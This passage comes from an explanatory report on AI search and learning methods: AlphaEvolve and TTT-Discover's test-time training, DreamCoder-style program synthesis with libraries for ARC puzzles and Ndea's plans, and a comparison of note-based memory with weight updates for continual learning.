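where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest priority. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. A job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory scores −3 on a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free. It scores about −4.9 on a machine with 4 cores and 64 GB free, which leaves the large memory available for a job that needs it.

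Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, compared with the formula it replaced. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide a matrix calculation used in training Gemini. This made the kernel, the low-level code that runs the calculation on a chip, 23% faster on average than the version experts had tuned, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

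Anyone can check the mathematical results, because the team published the constructions. The data-centre and training figures are Google's own measurements, but the baselines were working systems that Google already had good reason to optimise.

The list of uses grew in 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 30% reduction in the errors of a system that detects genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. A neural network for planning power grids found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. These before-and-after figures are promising, but the announcement doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with other methods given the same amount of computing. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic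 and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

Groups outside Google have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach does not depend entirely on Google's models or code.

### Training during the search

In AlphaEvolve, the prompts improve as the database fills up, but the model's weights stay frozen. TTT-Discover trains the model on its own attempts at the problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by training an adapter. In each of 50 rounds, the system chooses eight earlier solutions and generates 64 attempts to improve each one. It scores all 512 attempts, updates the adapter once, and adds the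 new solutions to its store. A full run makes 25,600 attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the model to raise its average score, which suits a model that people will use repeatedly. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted one excellent solution and had no further use for the model. They give the example of a kernel whose best known time is 2,000 microseconds. Reaching 1,900 might require a breakthrough, yet it would receive almost the same reward. Training on the average may also favor safe attempts that score fairly well.

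TTT-Discover therefore maximises a different quantity for each starting solution:

J = log E[e^(βR)]

R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β is a positive number that controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one strategy always earns a reward of 1, while a riskier one earns 2 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.2, so the safe strategy ranks higher under ordinary training. With β = 3, J is 3 for the safe strategy and log(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁶), or about 3.7, for the risky one. The ranking depends only on the averages as β approaches zero, and increasingly on the best result each strategy can produce as β grows.

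No fixed value of β worked well throughout training. A large β made training unstable early on, while a small β gave too weak a signal later, when improvements were tiny. The system therefore adjusts β for each starting solution so that no update changes the model's behaviour too much.

A second formula decides which earlier solutions to extend. It adapts a rule from game-playing programs and gives each stored solution s the score

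Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward among the attempts that started from s, or the reward of s itself if the system has not yet extended it. P(s) is larger for solutions near the top of the ranking, n(s) counts how often the system has extended s or its descendants, T counts all extensions so far, and c sets the weight given to exploration. The system can therefore choose a solution again because an earlier attempt from it scored very well or because it and its descendants have rarely been extended. TTT-Discover uses the maximum reward for Q(s), rather than the average that game-playing programs usually use, for the same reason that it replaces the average reward in training.

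### How much the training adds

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the effects of saving solutions and of training the model separately. They used TriMul, a competition to write the fastest kernel for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The four versions below made the same number of attempts with the same model. The numbers are running times in microseconds on an NVIDIA H100 chip. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

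| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on saved solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training barely reduced the time when each attempt started from scratch. Building on saved solutions cut the time by more than half without any training, but only the combination beat the human record. The training objective also mattered. A version that built on saved solutions but trained on average reward got the time down only to 1,986. Each figure appears to come from one run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance, but the gap between 5,352 and 2,061 is hard to explain by chance.

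The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less clean. The first problem in the next table, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets. For each difference k, one counts the pairs that have one number from each set and differ by k. The goal is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. Any valid construction proves an upper limit, so lower is better. For the autocorrelation inequalities, the goal is also to find the best possible constant. For AlphaEvolve, the table gives the better of two published versions.

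| Problem | Best human result | AlphaEvolve | Best of 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

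TTT-Discover won the first two and lost the third. On Erdős's problem, its improvement over AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's over the human record. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, and independent attempts by the frozen gpt-oss-120b also beat AlphaEvolve's result on that problem. Some of TTT-Discover's lead there must therefore come from the model or the number of attempts. TTT-Discover also tested OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts, and OpenEvolve did worse on all three problems. That test was somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve because its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room before they finished.

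The margins varied on other tasks. On a geometry problem from a past programming contest, TTT-Discover improved a program that would have placed fifth into one that would have won by 567,062 points to 566,997. In a second kernel competition, it did not beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin. On one dataset for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method. OpenEvolve scored 0.70, so training added little there.

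A run costs about $500 for the model's sampling and training on a rented service, plus the cost of running the candidates. On the mathematical problems, each attempt could use up to ten minutes of computing time, or as much as 4,300 hours over a full run. These costs are small for a kernel that will run in data centres for years.

### Whether the score measures the right thing

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scorer. This rules out tasks that require manual experiments, including much of the work in natural science. Where a scorer exists, it also has to measure what people want.

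For the noise-removal task, TTT-Discover used a reward that measured average error on held-out data, and limited a second statistical measure so that the search could not reduce the error by making that measure worse. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the method, still cautioned that better scores on such benchmarks may not lead to new biological insight. The organisers of the TriMul kernel competition raised a similar concern. They praised the kernel but noted that it stores numbers at reduced precision, which the rules allowed but which could make calculations unstable in a full-scale application.

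Google's engineers limited this risk by restricting what the search could change. The data-centre formula only ranks machines that another system has already found suitable, so a bad formula might waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. AlphaEvolve changed how the Gemini kernel splits up its calculation, but not the mathematics. When it edited code more freely, human experts checked the final version. These precautions were sensible, but they required human expertise.

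The amount of human work varies widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the team set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Both accounts may be right, because a first scorer can be quick to write, but its gaps often appear only after the search produces a useless result that scores well.

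### Flat scores and AlphaProof

A faithful scorer can still give no direction. If every attempt at a problem scores zero, a structured search has no reason to extend one rather than another, and training fails as well. TTT-Discover makes an attempt more or less probable in proportion to

A = e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1

apart from a penalty for drifting away from the original model. When R is zero for every attempt, both exponentials equal 1, A is zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict their method to problems with continuous rewards and call the extension to rare or pass-fail rewards the most important direction for future work.

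People can sometimes redesign the score to capture smaller improvements. A matrix multiplication method uses a whole number of multiplications, so a program that is close to reaching 48 gets the same score as any other that reaches 49. Novikov and colleagues also scored how often a program reached its lowest count from different random starting points. The search could then favour changes that made good results more frequent, even before any change produced a new record.

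AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, deals with the problem differently. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and it searches a tree whose branches are possible next steps. A complete proof either passes or fails, so the score is highly reliable but gives little guidance during the search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe how, for a hard problem, AlphaProof has a language model write easier related problems and then trains on them by reinforcement learning. If the original asks for a proof about all whole numbers, for instance, an easier variant might cover only even numbers or add a helpful assumption. The system can solve some of the variants, which gives it successes to learn from. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

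This approach works only if solving the easier problems teaches something needed to solve the original. A strong student can solve an Olympiad problem in hours, but for an open research problem, there may be nobody who knows which simpler version keeps the difficult part.

### Language models as scorers

Language models might help overcome these obstacles by writing the scorers or judging the candidates. AlphaEvolve already allows a limited form of this. A separate model can grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as a solution's simplicity, and the system can add the grade to the scores or reject programs that fail. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised AlphaEvolve for this use. They suggest having models assess broad ideas first, then running the resulting code to test it.

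Evidence from question answering is mixed. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) tested TTRL, which rewards a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. On 176 test questions, TTRL raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights from 0.256 to 0.335 without an outside scorer. On programming questions, though, the score fell from 0.250 to 0.208. Lu and Kankanhalli chose questions on which some form of test-time training usually helped, so the average gain may be smaller on other questions.

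Majority voting is poorly suited to discovery. It works when a model's most common answer is usually right, but in a search for a new record, almost none of the attempts contain the answer needed. Training the model on the majority answer would make that answer even rarer.

A separate judge avoids this problem, but even a low error rate produces many false positives in a large search. If a judge wrongly gave top marks to one bad solution in a thousand, it would pass about 26 bad solutions among 25,600 attempts. A single real breakthrough would be hidden among them, and a structured search would have spent much of its effort extending the bad solutions. A model judge therefore helps most when a slower, reliable test can check the solutions it scores highest. Model-written scorers are more promising for clearly defined problems, because people can inspect the code before the search begins.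 People would still need to revise the scorers whenever the search exposed a gap, and that work took AlphaEvolve's users months.

### The case for structured search as the next step

The TriMul experiment comes close to meeting the test set out earlier, which requires a capability that scaling up today's methods would not supply at reasonable cost. With the same model and number of attempts, independent sampling produced a kernel that took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's. It is unclear whether a stronger model would close this gap with independent sampling alone. The experiment used a model far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which might find good kernels in a few attempts. But Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with a stronger underlying model, so better models may make structured search more productive rather than redundant.

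The method also resembles existing forms of test-time adaptation. AlphaEvolve is a refinement loop with a large, well-organised memory of earlier candidates, and some ARC entrants evolved programs in much the same way. The method extends test-time adaptation to an important but narrow class of problems, those that have informative scores and are worth thousands of attempts.

The amount of computing required also limits program search. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single candidate, so a search with 2,000 such candidates would take 200,000 hours of computing. Running evaluations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce that total. Training requires additional computing, which *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes to reduce by splitting the work between two models. A small model learns during the search which changes to suggest, and a larger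 model with frozen weights turns the suggestions into code.

A search produces a program or construction that can last for as long as people find it useful. Google's data-centre formula had been in service for more than a year by May 2025. A flawed program can last just as long, although engineers can read it and replace it. The skill gained during a search, however, does not carry over to the next problem. TTT-Discover's adapter only has to solve one problem, and the next run starts again from the original weights. AlphaEvolve's database also belongs to a single problem. Novikov and colleagues suggest, as a next step, training future base models to reproduce what the search achieves. Without that training, finding a second kernel takes about as much work as finding the first, unless an engineer notices that some of the old code would help and supplies it as the starting program.

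## Program search with a growing library, from DreamCoder to Ndea

François Chollet has proposed a system that would solve each problem by searching for a program. It would then save the program's useful parts in a library and reuse them in later searches without an engineer's help. The idea goes back to DreamCoder, a research system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, and several ARC solvers have since tried parts of it. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to build a full version, but as of June 2026 the company had not announced a working system.

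### Intuition and exact structure

Chollet's chapter in *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. The first relies on similarity, as when someone who has seen many beetles classifies a new one by its resemblance to the others. Neural networks are good at this. The second relies on exact structure and can require only two examples, as when a programmer notices that two functions contain the same steps and moves those steps into a third function.

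Programs and neural networks are each poor at some tasks the other does well. In an example from Chollet, a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length, whereas a network trained to sort five numbers needs a lot of data, still makes mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten. For recognising handwritten digits, he thinks thousands of lines of ordinary code, counting closed loops and locating centres of mass, might reach 90% accuracy, but training a network is simpler and more reliable. The sorting example applies to a network trained only to sort, since a current language model can write the Python program.

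Chollet wants to use both. As The Decoder describes the plan, a neural network extracts reusable pieces from large datasets and stores them in a library. For each new problem, the network suggests promising pieces, and a discrete search combines them into programs and tests them. The search is discrete because it chooses between separate operations instead of adjusting numbers gradually. When the system keeps writing similar subroutines for different tasks, it adds a general version to the library.

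In Chollet's plan, all copies of the system share one library, so any problem "would only need to be solved once". An entry could be ordinary code or a trained network. Some systems, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, already mix the two, but people designed AlphaGo's search. Chollet wants the system to produce the search as well.

### How quickly the number of programs grows

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits some examples, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a language for grid puzzles has a library of 50 operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, and the solution to a puzzle takes six of them in a row. There are 50⁶ possible programs of that length, or about 15.6 billion. If a new operation that combines three of the steps is added to the library, the solution takes four steps from 51 operations,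 and there are 51⁴ possible programs, or about 6.8 million. That is roughly 2,300 times fewer. A computer that tested a million programs a second would need about 4.3 hours for the first search and 7 seconds for the second. Real languages have even more possible programs, because operations also need details such as which colour or shape to use.

A neural guide can cut the number much further. If it narrows each choice to five likely operations, only 5⁶ = 15,625 six-step programs remain. But the right operation has to be on the shortlist every time. If it is there 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, the probability that the correct program remains after six choices is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The library entry reduces the number of choices to four and raises the probability to 66%, so a good library makes an imperfect guide more useful.

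Chollet thinks a network could learn this kind of intuition from millions of successful searches. He may well be right, but a new system can solve very few problems, so it has few successful searches to learn from.

### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder deals with this problem by building its library and training its guide together. It starts with a small set of basic operations and a set of problems, each defined by a few examples. It then repeats a cycle of solving, compressing and "dreaming".

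In the solving phase, a neural network uses each problem's examples to estimate which operations the solution is likely to contain. The search tries the most probable programs first and keeps any that reproduce all the examples. Early on, the search solves only easy problems.

The compressing phase looks for pieces that several solutions share. Put simply, DreamCoder tries to minimise

C = |D| + Σ |pᵢ|

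|D| is the length of the library's definitions, and |pᵢ| is the length of the solution to problem i when written with the library. Take the entry that replaces three steps. If only one six-step solution uses it, that solution shrinks to four steps, but the definition adds three, so C rises from 6 to 7. If two solutions use it, C falls from 12 to 11. The entry is worth keeping from its second use. DreamCoder's actual measure is based on probabilities, and it also rewrites solutions in equivalent forms, because two programs may share a structure that their original wording hides.

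In the dreaming phase, the system trains its guide. A handful of solved problems would be too little data, so DreamCoder also generates random programs from its library and runs them. Each program's outputs become a new problem, with the program as its known solution. As the library improves, these invented problems resemble the real ones more closely, and the guide trained on them helps more in the next round of solving.

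DreamCoder can use functions it finds in one round to build others in the next. On problems about lists of numbers, it built a function for filtering a list, used it to find the largest element, and eventually used its library to sort. In the paper's tests, versions without the library or without the guide generally solved fewer new problems. This is good evidence for the approach, though the problems were small and people had chosen them to have a lot in common. Ndea acknowledges DreamCoder's influence, and its podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, devoted an episode to DreamCoder in April 2026, with Ellis as the guest.

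### What ARC solvers have borrowed

The best systems in the 2020 ARC contest also searched through combinations of operations, but people had written the operations in advance and the set did not grow. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) notes that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed or redesigned puzzles that were too easy to solve with this kind of brute-force search.

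SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, improves the guide but has no library. A language model writes candidate Python programs and revises them over many rounds, and SOAR then trains the model on the record of that search. It can also train on failed programs by relabeling them as correct solutions to other puzzles, much as DreamCoder trains on its dreams. For example, a program that slides shapes to the left when they should fall can be relabeled as a solution to a puzzle in which they slide left.

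Chollet and colleagues report that SOAR improved open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%, without a hand-built programming language or a set of human solutions. However, the SOAR paper gives 52% as the share of public test puzzles solved, not the improvement. What SOAR's model learns from its searches stays in its weights and can help with later puzzles, unlike what TTT-Discover's adapter learns.

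Eric Pang's system uses the other half of DreamCoder's cycle, building a library. It evolves Python programs for each puzzle and collects abstractions that guide further synthesis. Chollet and colleagues gave it a runner-up prize in 2025, but their report has no comparison of the system with and without its library. This makes it hard to tell how much the library contributed and how much came from the language model that wrote the code.

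AlexNot uses no neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe it as an evolutionary search for programs that compress a puzzle's examples. Pattern-matchers based on ARC's "core knowledge" of objects and counting guide the search. They report that AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle.

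| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzle set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic search | 13.3% (self-reported) | Public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | Test-time training of a small language model | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Both of the above | 31.5% (self-reported) | Contest leaderboard | Not reported |
| Land's solver | Commercial language models using text, images and code | 76.1% (self-reported) | Public | $19.69 |
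| Land's solver | The same | 72.9% (verified) | Semi-private | $38.99 |

Case and Danger call AlexNot's score "on par" with the top three in the 2025 contest, but those teams were tested on private puzzles. The gain from adding AlexNot to NVARC is also uncertain, since the live leaderboard and the final ranking use different puzzles. AlexNot's speed is more impressive. It needed less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles on the contest's hardware, so a team can add it to a slower system with little extra running time.

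AlexNot is not yet a growing library. Case and Danger leave combining it with DreamCoder and language models to future work, and they say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### Ndea and symbolic descent

Ndea's founding statement presented program synthesis and deep learning as equally important. Ndea compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, just before neural networks took over image recognition. It planned to use a neural network to guide the program search, as described in Chollet's book.

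By April 2026 Chollet was describing something more radical, "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", with a method he called symbolic descent. Ndea posted this quotation from his interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. The chapter list of Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* includes "Replacing neural nets with compact symbolic programs". According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatically generated summary of the interview, Ndea wants to replace the large network fitted to data with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, on the principle that the shortest explanation is the most likely to hold for new cases. The summary lists the chance of success as around 10 to 15%.

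The name "symbolic descent" refers to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent works because a tiny change in a weight changes the loss only slightly, so the slope shows which direction is better. Programs have no such slope, because nothing lies halfway between rotating a grid and cropping it, and replacing one operation with another can ruin an almost correct program. Symbolic descent needs another way to tell which of two wrong programs is closer to being right, and Ndea has yet to announce a method.

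A 2024 paper by Céline Hocquette, who now works at Ndea, and Andrew Cropper suggests searching for short logical rules instead of a long program that turns a whole input into a whole output. Their method breaks each example into many small facts, such as the colour of a particular cell, and looks for rules that connect the input facts to the output facts. If a puzzle mirrors its grid, for instance, a single rule can specify where each cell's colour comes from. This makes the search easier, provided that the puzzle can be broken up in this way.

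Ndea still appears to want a neural network to guide its search. In February it advertised for someone with deep learning and reinforcement learning experience to work on search guidance. Its other posts from January to early June 2026 are mostly interviews, and none presents a system or benchmark result. The proposal therefore has to be judged on its logic and on other people's experiments.

### What to keep and how to find it again

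Compression is a sensible rule for choosing library entries, but it selects whatever past problems happened to share. ARC's designers gave every puzzle a different rule, so the pieces that recur are likely to be very general, such as finding the objects in a grid. These are useful but save only a step or two. Mistakes can also enter the library. The faulty program from the falling-shapes puzzle moves every shape down by four cells. If the system saved it as a general tool for falling objects, later solutions that used it would repeat the error.

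A library can also become too large. The four-step search had 6.8 million possible programs with 51 operations. With 354 operations it would have about 15.7 billion, slightly more than the six-step search that the library was supposed to shorten. About 300 irrelevant entries would therefore cancel the library's benefit, and Chollet's global library would presumably have far more than that. The search would then depend on how well the guide finds the few entries that matter. Ndea's *February 2026 Podcast Recap* (2026) similarly describes the real challenge as "making the right parts of the search space searchable at all".

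Training such a guide can be difficult. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes an attempt to train a scoring function to steer an evolutionary search towards the correct output grid. This worked less well than the researchers had hoped, and the small network they had built to supply candidates turned out to be the better solver, with about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The search covered grids, not programs, so the result is only indirect evidence about Chollet's design.

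Perception is a different kind of obstacle. An ARC grid has clean cells in ten colours, and a short program can account for every cell. A photograph contains noise and many small variations, so a program that reproduced it exactly would have to be very long. A search can accept some error in return for a shorter program, and this seems to work when the data consist of a few measured quantities. Case and Danger report that a version of AlexNot rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements, although in those cases people had already decided what to measure.

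Program search systems usually handle images by using a neural network to interpret them. Ndea has featured work in which programs use a vision-language model to describe a picture and then reason about the description. This is reportedly more reliable than a long chain of reasoning and uses fewer tokens. The approach fits Chollet's idea that library entries can be networks. But the network's mistakes carry over into the program. If a network identifies each object correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten objects in a scene right only 60% of the time.

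It is also unclear how far a library would transfer beyond puzzles. A function that drops shapes to the bottom of a grid would not help someone prepare a tax return. More general functions for sorting, searching or statistics would help, but programmers have already written and published those. A machine-built library would be most valuable in fields where problems share a structure that nobody has yet turned into code.

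### Whether language models make the library unnecessary

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, October 2024) argued that deep learning was not enough to beat the benchmark. Language models have since done very well on it. Land's solver uses commercial models to produce up to 29 candidate solutions by reasoning in text, looking at images or writing code, then uses further model calls to choose between them. Gemini 3 Deep Think did better still, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own symbolic rules for unfamiliar games. A 2026 tutorial at POPL, a programming languages conference, is titled *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models*, which suggests that specialists in that field are asking the question too.

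Chollet can reply that these systems support his view. *Deep Learning with Python* counts a chain of reasoning as a search in natural language, and by that definition reasoning models were already doing part of what he recommended. This reply has some merit, but such a broad definition makes his proposal hard to test. Its use of exact, reusable code and a growing library still sets it apart. The same chapter says that language models cannot recombine the functions they have learned into new programs, which looks too strong after Astra's results.

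A better reply is that language models are expensive. On the same public puzzles, Land's solver cost more than 560,000 times as much per puzzle as AlexNot, but it also solved almost six times as many, and there is no evidence that AlexNot would catch up with more time. Using AlexNot first and the language models only for the remaining puzzles would save little. Even if AlexNot's correct answers could always be identified, 87% of the puzzles would still go to the language models, probably including most of the hard ones.

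The argument that program search needs less data is stronger in principle. Program search can work from two or three examples, while a language model depends on pretraining with a huge amount of text. But developers do that training once for all of a model's users, and the trained model also needs only a few examples of a new puzzle. AlexNot also has prior knowledge, in the form of its pattern-matchers. The advantage in data would matter most in a field with little text or code to train on. ARC is no longer such a field, since developers can generate as many puzzles as they like.

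On present evidence, program search with a growing library does not pass the test for a next step. No ARC system described here has shown that its library makes later problems substantially easier to solve, which is a library's main purpose. The strongest competitor to this approach may be a language model that also builds a library. A coding agent that saves its tested functions in a folder, and searches that folder before writing new ones, already has a guide, a library and a way to check its work. Unlike DreamCoder, it would not regularly compress the library or retrain the guide on the library's contents.

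## Whether lasting learning needs new weights or only notes

A coding agent that saves its tested functions in a folder can reuse them in later jobs, although its weights never change. Some researchers expect written notes and longer context windows to give AI systems most of what people learn on the job. Others think lasting experience has to go into the weights. A July 2026 comparison of eight methods found weaknesses in both approaches.

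### The case for frozen weights

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues against this position but first sets it out fairly. Training a model takes far more examples than a person would need, but developers train it once and then use it in billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and it keeps getting better at that. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. If a context window could hold those six months of experience, the model could use them every time it started work.

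A rough calculation suggests that this is plausible. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book. At that rate, an employee who read and wrote 100 pages a day would get through about 5.3 million tokens in 125 working days. The largest context windows held one to two million tokens at the start of 2026, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer. Windows would have to become roughly three to five times larger to hold that much, and developers have achieved bigger increases before.

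A model also has to make good use of what is in its context window. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that quality may drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. In August 2025, he said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", but it is unclear from the remark whether he expected the solution to involve changing the model's weights.

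Transformer quotes two writers who doubt that the problem needs a special solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims, more cautiously, that models would transform society even if they never learned continually. His claim could be true even if Patel is right about the science.

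### Patel's case for changing the weights

AI companies currently train models on large numbers of tasks whose results a program can check. Patel adds that the tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. This is easy with code, because each copy gets its own version of the software, but hard with an online shop such as Amazon, which would detect and block a thousand bots in its checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming.

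Engineers can build simulated shops and email programs, but nobody can faithfully simulate an election, a court case or a new company. Each real attempt takes months or years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see what made the difference. To become good at such work, a system must learn a lot from little real experience.

This is a strong argument against relying on simulated training alone, but it doesn't show that the learning has to change the weights. A model can often learn a new pattern from a few examples in its context window, while training usually takes many more, so scarce experience could equally be a reason to prefer learning in context.

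Patel's case for weights therefore depends on his other arguments. As a context grows, the model has to store and reread a larger KV cache (the intermediate results it keeps for every token), and he doesn't think the cache can keep growing indefinitely. He also thinks that compressing experience helps a learner generalise from it. Finally, AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and he considers it a waste that the models learn almost nothing from that work.

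Notes can support some lasting learning. A one-line rule may capture the lessons of a day's work, and a company could share useful notes among all its agents. It is less clear how notes could hold a skill that nobody can put into words, such as a negotiator's sense of when to stop pushing. According to the forum post, learning in context may mostly recombine ideas a model already has, whereas training could form new ones. The dispute depends on how much of a job people or models can write down, which nobody has measured.

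Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change to the algorithms and thinks a solution is "three or four or five" big papers away. But he has also compared a language model to a processor and its context window to working memory. On that view, choosing what to load into the window is an important engineering skill for now.

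### How an agent learns from notes

For each new task, a note-keeping agent searches its memory for entries on similar tasks, puts the useful ones into its context window and attempts the task. It then stores a new entry containing the task, its answer and any feedback.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a database test that shows what a useful note might contain. An agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon products with uninformative column names. Prices for electronics are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. Suppose the agent reports that the average electronic product costs $2,499 and learns that this is wrong. It looks at a few products and writes: "Electronics: the prc column is in cents, so divide by 100. Other groups use dollars." When a later question asks for electronics under $20, the agent retrieves the note and writes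 the correct query on its first try. A correct answer scores 1 − q/15 points, where q is the number of exploratory queries, so cutting these from four to one raises the score from 0.73 to 0.93.

After question 20, the designers add a column with updated electronics prices to the database but leave the old column in place. A query based on the note still runs without an error but returns outdated prices. An agent with no notes would have inspected the columns and might have noticed the new one.

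Methods differ in how they write and maintain the text. GEPA rewrites the instructions at the start of the prompt. A model reflects on earlier attempts and proposes new wording, and GEPA keeps the versions that score best on a small set of test questions. ACE maintains a longer document, called a playbook, and edits individual entries. This is meant to avoid losing detail, as happens when a model repeatedly summarises its own summary. In one set-up, a model labels each entry helpful, harmful or neutral after a task, and a second step adds new entries under headings such as "common mistakes to avoid".

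In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) tested more than ten memory systems on sequences of tasks. Without memory, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 on tests of software tool use and questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. ExpRAG, which retrieves the most similar past tasks, raised this to 0.59. ReMem, which also lets the agent prune and reorganise its notes while it works, reached 0.58. Most of the benefit came from a few tests. ExpRAG raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 0.55 to 0.70 but barely changed the scores on contest mathematics.

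Four of the memory systems did worse than no memory, with averages between 0.48 and 0.52. The agents were also told whether each answer was correct, feedback that many real jobs don't provide. Choosing what to write down is a skill in itself, though these are 2025 models and newer ones may write better notes.

### Eight methods on the same sequence of tasks

Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared saving notes with updating weights under a single protocol. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with its long reasoning mode turned off. They distinguish between a model moving into a new domain, such as from finance to biology, and a model facing the same task while the world changes.

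In each experiment, the model goes through K stages in a fixed order. Between stages, a method may change the weights, the prompt or anything else, within a set computing budget. The researchers then test the model on every stage, including those it has not reached. If R(i, j) is its accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, and R(0, j) is its accuracy before any training, two averages describe what it has learned:

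backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over stages 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over stages 2 to K

Backward transfer is negative when later training damages earlier abilities. Forward transfer is positive when earlier training helps with a stage the model hasn't seen yet.

| Method | What changes | How the update works |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompt | Rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best |
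| ACE | Playbook | Adds, keeps and drops individual entries |
| SFT | All weights | Trains on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Trains on the new stage while staying close to the predictions of the model's previous version |
| GRPO | All weights | Generates several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable |
| SDPO | All weights | Trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones |
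| Cartridges | A small trained KV cache | Condenses the material into a cache that a frozen model loads with each question |
| In-place TTT | Some weights | Updates them while reading an input, then resets them |

Harrington and colleagues describe SDFT and SDPO as distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another model or, as here, of an earlier version of itself. GRPO is their main example of online reinforcement learning.

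**New domains.** The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised accuracy by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE also improved on finance and then declined. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Scores for Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or got worse.

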